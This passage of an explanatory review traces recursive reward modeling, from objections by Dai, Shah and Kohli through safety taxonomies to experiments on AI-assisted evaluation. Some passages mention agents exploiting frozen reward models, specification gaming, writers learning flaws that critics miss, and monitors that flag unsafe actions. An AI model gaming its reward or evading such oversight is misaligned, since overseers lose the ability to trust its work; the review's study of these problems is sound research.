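Dai answered that the problem arises even with one agent and one user, and compared the user to an AI whose utility function makes sense only over a narrow range of inputs.

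Some invented numbers show how easily a helper that maximises such a function could end up outside that range. Suppose the user scores familiar plans correctly, from 0 to 10, but gives every unfamiliar plan a random score from 0 to 20, whatever it is worth. If the helper considers one unfamiliar plan, there is a 50% chance that it outscores every familiar one. If the helper considers ten, the chance that at least one does so is

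$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 0.999$$

The helper picks the plan with the highest score, so it almost always picks one whose score is meaningless. Leike's fallback removes only the plans that the user recognises as unfamiliar. If the user says "I don't know" to half of the unfamiliar plans, the chance that the helper picks a plan with a meaningless score is still about 94%. If the user recognises nine in ten, the chance is about 40%.

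Dai's argument about definitions is the stronger one. "Behaves in accordance with the user's intentions" has no clear meaning in situations where the user has no sensible intentions, and an agent that searches widely is likely to reach such situations. Leike's choice of what to work on first is still defensible, because knowing exactly where human judgment fails is of little use if you can't get an agent to follow even good judgment. Dai's objection is more pressing for recursive reward modeling than for the Atari experiments, where annotators judged a few seconds of a simple game. The recursion is meant to let people approve work beyond their own experience. Helpers might warn the user when a plan is too unfamiliar to judge, but they learned what to warn about from the same user.

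### Rohin Shah grows more optimistic

Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, reviewed the proposal in issue 34 of the Alignment Newsletter in November 2018 and had several doubts about it. He saw it as a kind of *narrow value learning*, in which a system learns a reward function for a particular task and doesn't try to work out the "true human utility function".

One response to recursive reward modeling was that it seemed less recursive than amplification or debate. Those two methods split an argument into smaller arguments, which can be split again in the same way. In recursive reward modeling, the helper's task usually differs in kind from the main task. Summarising a plot, for example, isn't a small version of writing a novel. An agent that gets better at writing novels therefore doesn't automatically become a better helper, and the user may have to train each helper separately.

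Shah also thought the method needed tasks that finish quickly. An agent that teaches maths to children would take days or months to produce results to evaluate. If it needed about 5,500 comparisons, as many as an agent learning an Atari game, and each involved two new three-month courses, it would have to teach 11,000 courses. Helpers could make each course easier to judge but couldn't make the children learn faster. The user could judge lesson plans instead, but would then be rewarding plans that look effective, even if they aren't.

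He was also unsure about separating the reward model from the policy, which Leike and colleagues considered an advantage. He granted that a description of what to do is probably easier to inspect than learned behaviour, and that people can often teach a reward function with less data. But the design requires developers to use reward functions, which he found unintuitive to work with. He suspected that if agents could understand natural language, he wouldn't want to translate instructions into a reward function for them to maximise. Developers of language models later combined the two approaches by using learned reward models to train systems that take instructions in ordinary language.

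By issue 79 of the Alignment Newsletter, in January 2020, Shah had become "more optimistic". He was responding to a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). Leike, who by then led DeepMind's agent alignment team, said in the interview that he wanted a method for agents in general, not just for systems that answer questions, because people would want agents that act, for instance by writing emails. He also said people would split up the evaluation at first, but recursive reward modeling could in principle automate this too.

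Shah changed his mind mainly because he had come to see more value in methods for getting a system to do specific tasks, compared with methods that try to infer human values. In the same issue he wrote that he didn't think a formal account of human values was necessary, and that a common-sense understanding would be enough. Dai, by contrast, thought that nobody could even define the problem properly without understanding how human users fail.

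Shah was less convinced by ReQueST, the method that asks people about imaginary behaviour so that an agent can learn about danger without causing it. In the experiments, the program that composed the imaginary behaviour had learned from an agent moving at random, which certainly gets into unsafe situations. Developers could train the program on safe human demonstrations instead, but then it would probably never imagine anything unsafe, and the reward model wouldn't learn what to avoid. The agent would have to stick to what the demonstrators did or eventually run into the danger. ReQueST therefore reduces the need for dangerous experience during training, but developers still need some source of information about what is dangerous.

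### The podcast with Buck Shlegeris

Later in 2020, Shah discussed two years of alignment research with Buck Shlegeris in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. Shlegeris was then a researcher at MIRI and had co-written the 2018 amplification paper. He said amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling were better ideas than he had expected anyone to find, but he wasn't very optimistic that any of them would work.

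Shlegeris preferred amplification to recursive reward modeling because he thought the latter left a person to decide at every level how to split up the evaluation. Shah replied that one of the agents helping with the evaluation could be trained to split it up, and that people at DeepMind were considering this. Shlegeris accepted the point.

Shlegeris and Shah both thought the methods depended on the *factored cognition hypothesis*, the claim that any task we care about can be split repeatedly into easier subtasks until each takes a person no more than a day, or even a few minutes. Shlegeris gave it a 30% to 50% chance of basically working out. Shah said that after a day's thought he might settle on any probability between 20% and 80%.

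Shah was hopeful because the subtasks don't have to be obvious parts of the job. Someone who wants to run a company well could start by asking what a chief executive should think about. Shah thought the hard cases would be flashes of intuition, which are difficult to imagine splitting into five-minute jobs. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, for instance, would see at once that an answer had to be a continued fraction and then see which one.

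Insights like Ramanujan's, which nobody can break into steps, are less of a problem for recursive reward modeling than for imitating expert reasoning. The agent may use such an insight to produce a continued fraction, as long as the user and the helpers can check the result.

Checking can also require knowledge that only the agent has. Shah described an example from Christiano in which an agent has access to a library of a million books and writes a novel by stitching together passages from five of them. A supervisor who doesn't know where the agent looked would have to search the whole library, even if the agent had read only ten books. Supervising the agent would then take far more work than running it. A plagiarism checker, an obvious helper for the novel-writing agent in DeepMind's example, could have this problem even though its job is simpler than the agent's.

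### Narrow AI services

Shah had also noticed that recursive reward modeling doesn't depend on building one general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report published in early 2019, Eric Drexler argued that AI will more likely develop as a collection of services. A service, such as a superhuman translation system, gives bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. As developers automate more of AI research, services would help build better services, before anyone had a single agent able to do everything.

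Shah broadly agreed with Drexler. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that recursive reward modeling seemed to apply to Drexler's picture too, since it would help people specify more accurately what they want each service to do.

The fit is quite natural because most of the helpers in DeepMind's examples, such as one that summarises plots and another that looks for bugs, are already services. Dai's objection is weaker for a single service, since a translation system has little opportunity to reshape its user's surroundings. But a thousand services together might still do so, and nobody would have trained any of them to detect it.

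### Kohli and Shah on specification

At DeepMind, Pushmeet Kohli led a team that worked on the safety of present-day machine learning, alongside the group that worked on general AI. In an interview published as *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he rejected the idea that safety is a tax on the real work. He compared safety to a seatbelt, which hardly matters on a one-kilometre drive but makes someone driving round the world much more likely to arrive. If the risk of a serious accident were one in a million per kilometre, it would be about 4% over the 40,000 kilometres round the Earth.

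Kohli described machine learning as a translation service that turns a specification into a system meant to satisfy it. But the specification is only partial. A network may label a photograph of a school bus correctly and then, after a tiny change to the image, label it an ostrich. Testers can't try every tiny change because there are far too many, so Kohli's team described all of them together as a single region, much as six flat surfaces enclose the infinitely many points in a room. They worked out what each layer of the network could do to that region. If every possible output is still "school bus", no change of that size can change the label.

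Someone has to write down a property before anyone can verify it. As Kohli put it, "you can only verify what you can specify". It is easy to write an equation saying that a tiny change to the input shouldn't alter the label, but not one that defines a car. Having four wheels isn't enough, for example, because a child's scooter may have four too. Kohli didn't know what language people should use to write the specification for a general system that could work on any problem.

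Shah liked the comparison with software, but in issue 57 of the Alignment Newsletter he disagreed about how far it applies. He guessed that engineers can formally state the safety rules for traffic-light software, where mistakes can be extremely damaging. Mistakes in advanced AI can also be extremely damaging, but nobody can formally specify what people want. He considered this "a qualitative difference" from earlier problems.

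In the comments, Shah gave an example from *program synthesis*, where a person describes what a program should do and the computer finds a program that fits. A new student who wants a sorting program will often specify only that each item in the output must be smaller than the next. The computer may then produce a program that always returns an empty list. The student can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, because sorting has a short, complete definition. A good novel has no such definition, so a person who closes one loophole can't be sure there are no others.

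The disagreement was narrower than it might seem, because Kohli also thought that deciding what to verify would be harder than verifying it. In the terms of the taxonomy, his team mainly worked on making a system's behaviour match its design specification, whereas reward modeling tries to make that specification match what people wanted. Shah's view seems more convincing for general systems because, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes, an agent usually gains by becoming more robust but gains nothing by correcting a faulty reward function. Kohli's seatbelt argument works best for failures that a developer would notice and lose money on, but a system that does well on a slightly wrong objective may still sell well.

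### What happened to assurance

As other people adopted the three categories, the meaning of "assurance" changed more than the meanings of "specification" and "robustness". Ortega and Maini had used it to mean both monitoring a system and being able to control it. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues took the categories directly from them and kept both parts of that meaning.

In 2021, CSET presented the division to a policy audience in an overview and separate briefs on robustness, interpretability and specification. The overview defines assurance as making sure that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system, and no longer mentions the off-switch. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) took the categories from CSET and described assurance as analogous to interpretability. It also called the three categories insufficient for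 aerospace, a field with a century of its own safety practice.

This loss matters in practice. A pilot who understands exactly why an automatic system is diving still needs a way to override it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "assurance" much more broadly, to mean the whole process of finding out whether a system performs as expected, which requires good specification, design and verification. On that definition, specification is part of assurance rather than a separate category. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, gives the "classical" list of safety problems as specification, robustness, scalable oversight and safe exploration. The list omits assurance, and the survey includes monitoring among the controls for security and privacy.

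### Other ways of dividing the subject

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a rival division in 2021 into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Alignment here covers much of what Ortega and Maini called specification, and systemic safety concerns the wider setting in which people use a system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this list as broader than the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. Suppose the office robot works perfectly, but someone breaks into the building's network through the robot's wireless connection. That failure would fall under systemic safety, but it has no obvious place in the three-part taxonomy.

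DeepMind's later paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead sorts harms by how they come about and groups those that call for similar countermeasures.

- *Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses the system to do harm.
- *Misalignment* means that the system pursues a goal its developers or users didn't intend.
- *Mistakes* are harms that happen without an adversary, and the paper expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent many of them.
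- *Structural risks* include harms from the way many people and many AI systems interact, and often each needs its own remedy.

DeepMind's strategy concentrates on misalignment and on misuse, which the 2018 taxonomy handled badly. Ortega and Maini defined the ideal specification as whatever the operator wants, so a system that faithfully helped a poisoner would meet it.

The new division also settles some cases that were hard to place in the old one. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the paper, gives specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as two ways misalignment arises. The boat in the lagoon and the shield-gathering agent therefore both count as misalignment, because each competently did something nobody wanted. The agents that walked into the lava would probably count as mistakes. Robustness no longer has its own category,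 and an adversarial input might now come under misuse if someone uses it to get dangerous instructions out of a model.

| Scheme | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ortega and Maini: specification, robustness, assurance | It separates a wrong objective from a failure to cope with disturbance | It has no place for malicious operators or wider social effects |
| CSET: the same three categories | Policymakers get simple definitions | Assurance no longer includes the power to intervene |
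| Hendrycks and colleagues: robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | It takes in the setting where people use a system | The name "monitoring" covers watching a system but not stopping it |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | It shows who or what causes the harm, and so which countermeasures to try | "Misalignment" alone doesn't show whether the reward or the training situations were at fault |

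The case of Dai's user is hard to classify under any of these schemes. The user means well, so it isn't misuse, and the agent does what the user approves of, so it may not look like misalignment either.

DeepMind's 2025 strategy for misalignment begins with *amplified oversight*, which means being able to tell whether an AI's answers are good even when the AI is more capable than its overseers. Dragan and colleagues show why this is hard with the example of AlphaGo's move 37, since even expert Go players didn't see how good the move was when AlphaGo made it. They propose having AI systems help people give feedback, and give debate as an example. Recursive reward modeling also uses AI systems to help people give feedback.

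They also want a separate AI system to monitor what an agent does. When the monitor can't determine whether an action is safe, it should reject the action or flag it for review. Leike had similarly hoped in 2018 that human users would recognise the limits of their judgment. If the reviewer is a person, the difficulty Dai described returns, because an action the monitor can't classify may well be unfamiliar to the reviewer too.

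## Experiments since 2018 on assisted evaluation

Recursive reward modeling works only if a trained helper improves a person's judgment, training an agent on those improved judgments makes the agent better, and people can repeat both steps over several levels. Researchers can test each condition separately. Testing the helper alone takes the fewest resources because it doesn't require training another agent.

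### Summaries of whole novels

By 2021 Leike and Christiano were both at OpenAI, where they managed a project to train language models to summarise novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, wanted a task that takes people a long time to judge. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and people would normally have to read a whole book before comparing two summaries of it. The team estimated that collecting feedback this way would have cost over 50 times as much per answer as the method they used.

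A program cut each book into short passages and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups, typically of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until one summary remained. Each round shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of ten, a novel of 100,000 words becomes 10,000 words of summaries, then 1,000, then 100.

At every level, people wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries to train a reward model. At the lowest level they could read the original passage. At higher levels they read the model's summaries from the level below, so they could judge a summary of half a novel in minutes without having read the book.

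The experiment is closer to amplification than to DeepMind's proposal, because the program splits up the work itself. Wu and colleagues describe it as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They add that it also counts as recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help a person judge the higher ones.

The lower summaries are both the material the model works from and the evidence the person judges by. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Labelers were told to judge each summary against the text directly beneath it, so a labeler one level up would have had no reason to object if the next summary repeated the mistake. In DeepMind's example of the fantasy novel, a helper reads the finished book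 separately, which gives it some chance of catching such an error.

The final test used 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in the models' training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human summaries and often read like lists of events. Summaries of whole books also scored well below the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues had named such accumulation as an open question in 2018.

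Training on more levels gave disappointing results. The team trained some models on only the lowest two levels and others on every level. The models with less training did about as well on whole books, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is that each round of training changes the model's lower-level summaries, so its higher-level inputs always differ slightly from those it trained on. However, extra training at the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level up.

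The models trained by reinforcement learning beat those that only imitated people's summaries, though they had also had much more data. For a fairer test, the team repeated the experiment on short passages. A model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons did better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, and people took a third as long to make a comparison as to write a demonstration. This is good evidence for DeepMind's preference for having people judge outputs rather than demonstrate the task. But the labelers could read the original passages, so the result is little evidence about judgments that depend on a model's help.

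### Model critiques and the people who used them

A second OpenAI team, which also included Leike, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). The critiques were the only assistance given to evaluators. In one example, a model was asked to describe the setting of a story about a king called Steve. It answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the story is set in the video game Minecraft.

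The team then asked labelers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques written by the model and could adopt or edit any. Those with help found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. When the model itself had written the summary, they found a flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

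People who see eight plausible complaints might accept some that are wrong. To check this, the team had labelers write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and then judge what the other labelers had found.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the summary's author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

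The critiques helped people without making them much less accurate. But even with eight critiques to choose from, people missed more than half of the planted flaws, so if a helper points out no flaws, the work may still have some.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not very hard for people, who needed ten minutes at most, and that most of the extra flaws were minor. They had first tried helping people compare two answers, but found that set-up harder to work with. This is unfortunate because reward modeling usually learns from comparisons. If a helper finds two more trivial omissions in each of two summaries, the person may still prefer the same summary as before.

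### What a model detects and what it can put into words

A helper that can tell an answer is bad is no use to a person unless it can also say what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between these two abilities by comparing two ways of choosing between answers.

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. In the *discrimination* test, the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate.
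3. In the *critique* test, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how serious each criticism is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one.
4. People rate the answers that each test kept.

The gap is the difference in quality between the answers kept in the two tests. A perfect chooser would score 75% against a random choice from the same pair, because half the time both choose the same answer, which counts as half a win, and the rest of the time the perfect chooser wins. If discrimination scored 65% and critique 60% (invented figures), the gap would be five points, which would suggest that the model had detected problems that its critiques did not convey.

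The team found such a gap for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle. The gap was reversed for addition and a reading-comprehension test, where critiques did better. On summaries, larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own answers were harder to fault, but the gap stayed about the same size.

Part of the gap may arise because a model learns to recognise the style of a labeler who often makes mistakes and marks down the summary for that reason, without having noticed any flaw. The critique test has an advantage too, because a person filters out the bad guesses. Still, the gap didn't shrink as models got larger, which is bad news for recursive reward modeling, where each helper has to explain the faults of a more capable agent.

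The experiment showed that assistance improved people's judgment, but nobody trained a summariser on the assisted ratings, and the models had learned only by imitating people. Saunders and colleagues suggest doing that training next, and then treating assistance as a task in itself, with assistants that help to train other assistants, such as "critiquers of critiquers". They also didn't know whether the critic would keep pace with the writer if reinforcement learning trained both. One reason to doubt it is that the Atari agents exploited their frozen reward models, and a writer trained against a critic will similarly tend to produce flaws that the critic misses.

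### Leike's reading of the evidence

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that the critique result had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling. He hadn't expected the model to help as much as it did, because it wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard. He acknowledged that the labelers might not have been very careful, or that fairly weak models might happen to be good at noticing random flaws.

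He found the gap between discrimination and critique "surprisingly small". His team had since tried and failed to produce a clear case of it on toy tasks and on a set of programming problems made for the purpose. But it worried him that larger models hadn't closed the gap.

His goal had also become more modest. In 2018 he wanted a method for agents in general, but he now wrote that recursive reward modeling "won't scale indefinitely" and only has to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research. A model doing such research could leave some flaws unmentioned, provided people had another way to find them.

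To show that people can judge research cheaply, he cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That figure is less impressive than it looks. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on

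$$0.25^2 + 0.75^2 \approx 63\%$$

of them. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right.

One objection to the method concerns knowledge that a model can't explain. Suppose a model writes a program that works only if a certain large number is prime. The model's guess that the number is prime is reliable, but it can't offer any evidence. Leike answered that a helper can point out the missing evidence, and people then throw the program away, as they would if the model were trying to sneak in a bug. The method therefore rejects some good work to avoid approving bad work. Leike thought this loss might be bearable in alignment research, which doesn't have to compete in a market.

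This answer is sound as long as the helper notices that the program depends on an unsupported claim. The critique experiment tested something similar with planted flaws, and people with help found fewer than half of them. Leike also conceded that if a program might be dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. He called it an important open question how much easier evaluation is when people can't rely on real-world feedback.

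Leike also addressed inner misalignment. He argued that if developers have a reward function they can trust in new situations, they can see misbehaviour as it happens and retrain the agent. He therefore wanted people to keep evaluating systems after deployment, so that a very capable system always has some chance of being under supervision. This might well have caught the agent that kept gathering shields. It offers less protection against an agent whose first serious mistake is irreversible, and Leike said that high-stakes settings would also need safe exploration.

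### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier with each level of critique. They reasoned that if checking a proof is easier than writing one, then checking a criticism of the proof should be easier still. At the first level, a judge sees two answers to a question, with the reasoning behind them, and writes a critique that gives their own answer. At the next level, another judge also sees two of these critiques, and so on. The researchers trained no models, so the experiments concern only the quality of judgment.

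In the *human-human* setting, 32 graduates answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams and critiqued the answers, with 64 questions in each of five tests. Accuracy rose at every level. On school maths, it was 66% for people answering alone, 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques, and 94% at the next level. On an English exam, the corresponding figures were 49%, 58%, 61% and 67%.

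Much of that improvement comes from having more people work on each question. A critique of critiques takes five people's work, counting the two answers and two critiques beneath it. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a majority vote among ordinary critiques that took the same total effort. The critique of critiques was four percentage points better in maths, which is two or three questions out of 64. The two methods did equally well, or nearly so, on the English exam and Chinese reading. The extra level seems to help only a little when the effort is equal.

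The *human-AI* setting is closer to the recursive proposal because the same people judged answers and critiques from Qwen2.5 models on questions the models answered better than the people did. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Test and model | Model alone | Person alone | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
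| Maths, smaller model | 46% | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Maths, larger model | 63% | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 52% | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 66% | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

People who could see two of a model's answers did better than the model had done alone, though with the larger model in English the difference was tiny. This is encouraging, because on their own they were weaker than the model. The results at higher levels are less encouraging. Accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four cases, and in the fourth it had already dipped one level earlier. If each test again had 64 questions, which would fit the percentages, these drops amount to one to three questions and may be due to chance. The results don't support the claim that judging gets easier with every level.

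In the *AI-AI* setting, models also did the judging, and they mostly failed to improve on their own first answers. When both answers put before a judge were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer about 1% of the time and Gemma2-9B, a Google model, about 14%. When one answer was right and one wrong, Qwen chose correctly in 56% of cases and Gemma in 42%. A chain of such judges would pass most early mistakes on to the next level, so in the simple model of error accumulation, where a fixed share of each level's error carries over, that share would be close to 1.

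### People who already believe the model

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people check a model they know is usually right. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always accepted its answer would score about 75%.

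In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. This made no significant difference overall, but it did help in cases where the model was wrong, which matter most for oversight. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

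In the second experiment, people had more time and better resources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning first. Half also received a list of GPT-4-written questions they could research to check the answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, one suggestion was to find out the exact meaning of a particular verb.

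People who had the list of suggested questions did no better than people without it (73% correct versus 74%). In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a beginner, so the quality of the list may be part of the explanation.

More troubling, people were more confident in the model's answer after searching online, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that whenever people found support for one of the model's claims, they trusted its conclusion more. Confidence rose even in the second wave, when participants got a \$15 bonus for every correct answer. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also got 73% right. The best two of them outscored all 106 participants who had seen one, but the worst two did very badly, and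 ten people are too few to support firm conclusions.

The researchers also tried to pass on what the two best had done by training a newer model on 72 records of how these people had researched their questions. The model did no better than when they simply asked it for the answer.

The tasks differed, which may explain why help clearly improved judgment in the critique experiment but not here. A labeler told that a summary omits the video game can check the story. Someone who knows no Lojban has nothing comparable to check against, and in the second experiment the help was a list of further questions rather than a specific fault. Help seems to work when a person can easily confirm it, as Leike and colleagues had assumed, but such help may not be available on every subject where people need it.

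Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, so it would stop working with the kind of agent that recursive reward modeling is for.

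### Training the evaluators

Two papers from October 2026 concern evaluators that are themselves trained. In both, the developers had to find a way to stop the evaluator from learning to look good without judging well.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually reward such a model for choosing the answer that people preferred. But the model can be right half the time by guessing, and training then reinforces its critique even if the critique is nonsense.

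Their remedy is a second model that checks the critiques. It learned from 12,000 examples in which people had explained their preferences, and the researchers then applied it to another 48,000 that had only a preference. For each pair of answers, it lists the points that a good critique should make. It then counts how many the critique gets right ($m$), leaves out or covers only partly ($u$) and gets wrong ($e$), and computes the score

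$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose the list has five points, and a critique gets three right, omits one and misstates one. It scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had omitted both, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. The reward model receives this score only when it also picks the preferred answer. Li and colleagues report that, on seven benchmarks for reward models, the method beat the alternatives they trained.

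This is close to the critiquers of critiquers that the OpenAI team had left for later, but here no person uses the critiques to reach a better judgment. People supplied their explanations beforehand, and another language model turned these into lists of points.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained an agent that splits up a task and hands the parts to copies of itself. Before a copy starts, the parent writes a list of weighted criteria for success, which it can't change afterwards. The same model later scores the copy's work against the list, and that score becomes the copy's reward.

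Criteria from an untrained model helped little and unreliably. Because the same model writes the criteria and does the work, Lyu and colleagues warn that rewarding it for criteria that go with success on the whole task could lead the two abilities to adapt to each other, so that scores rise while the work stays the same. They instead had the agent try the same subtask several times and used an outside check, either a program or a separate judge, to find out which attempts had succeeded. They then rewarded the model for criteria that scored successes above failures by a set margin. With a margin of 0.2, for example, a success that scores 0.7 and a failure that scores 0.6 would bring a penalty of 0.1.

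With this training, the agent beat strong earlier recursive agents by about 5 points on one text-based benchmark and 13 on another. Leike and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that the agents in their scheme could share parameters or be copies of one agent, and the result shows that this can be an advantage. But the advantage depends on the outside check, which the researchers used to identify the attempts that had worked, and recursive reward modeling is for tasks where no such check exists.

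### A person with helpers, or a hierarchy of reward models

The meaning of "recursive reward modeling" has shifted in some of these papers. Recchia and colleagues describe it as a structure in which increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems. Wen and colleagues describe it as splitting up tasks, applied to reward models. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, the helpers are agents that report to a person, and the reward model learns from that person's feedback. Leike kept to this version at OpenAI, where he wanted people to evaluate each assistance task separately and then use the assistance to evaluate the larger task.

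If the method is a hierarchy of reward models, the two papers from 2026 support it fairly directly, and a person's biases matter mainly at the bottom, where the first model learns from people. If a person instead gives the feedback at every level, those papers show only that developers can train evaluators that might make good helpers. The study of confirmation bias then matters much more, because the same person could make the same mistake at each level.

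| Experiment | Who judges, and with what help | Does an agent or evaluator train on the judgments? | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | People, using a model's lower-level summaries | Yes | Several, all of them summarising |
| Saunders and colleagues | People, using a model's critiques | No | One |
| Wen and colleagues, human-AI | People, using a model's answers and critiques | No | Up to three |
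| Recchia and colleagues | People, using a model's answers, arguments or research questions | No, apart from attempts to copy how people had worked | One |
| Li and colleagues | A reward model, with a second model checking its critiques | Yes | Two |
| Lyu and colleagues | The agent itself, using criteria it wrote in advance | Yes | As many as the agent creates |

Of these six experiments, only the one on novels trained a model on human feedback at two or more levels, using the model's own work at one level to help people judge the next. However, its helper and its agent did the same job, and feedback above the second level brought no measurable benefit. None of the six trained a helper for one kind of work, such as finding bugs, and then used the judgments people made with its help to train an agent for another kind. A direct test would take both steps, use the resulting agent to help people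 judge a third kind of work, and compare each stage with what the same people could have taught without help.
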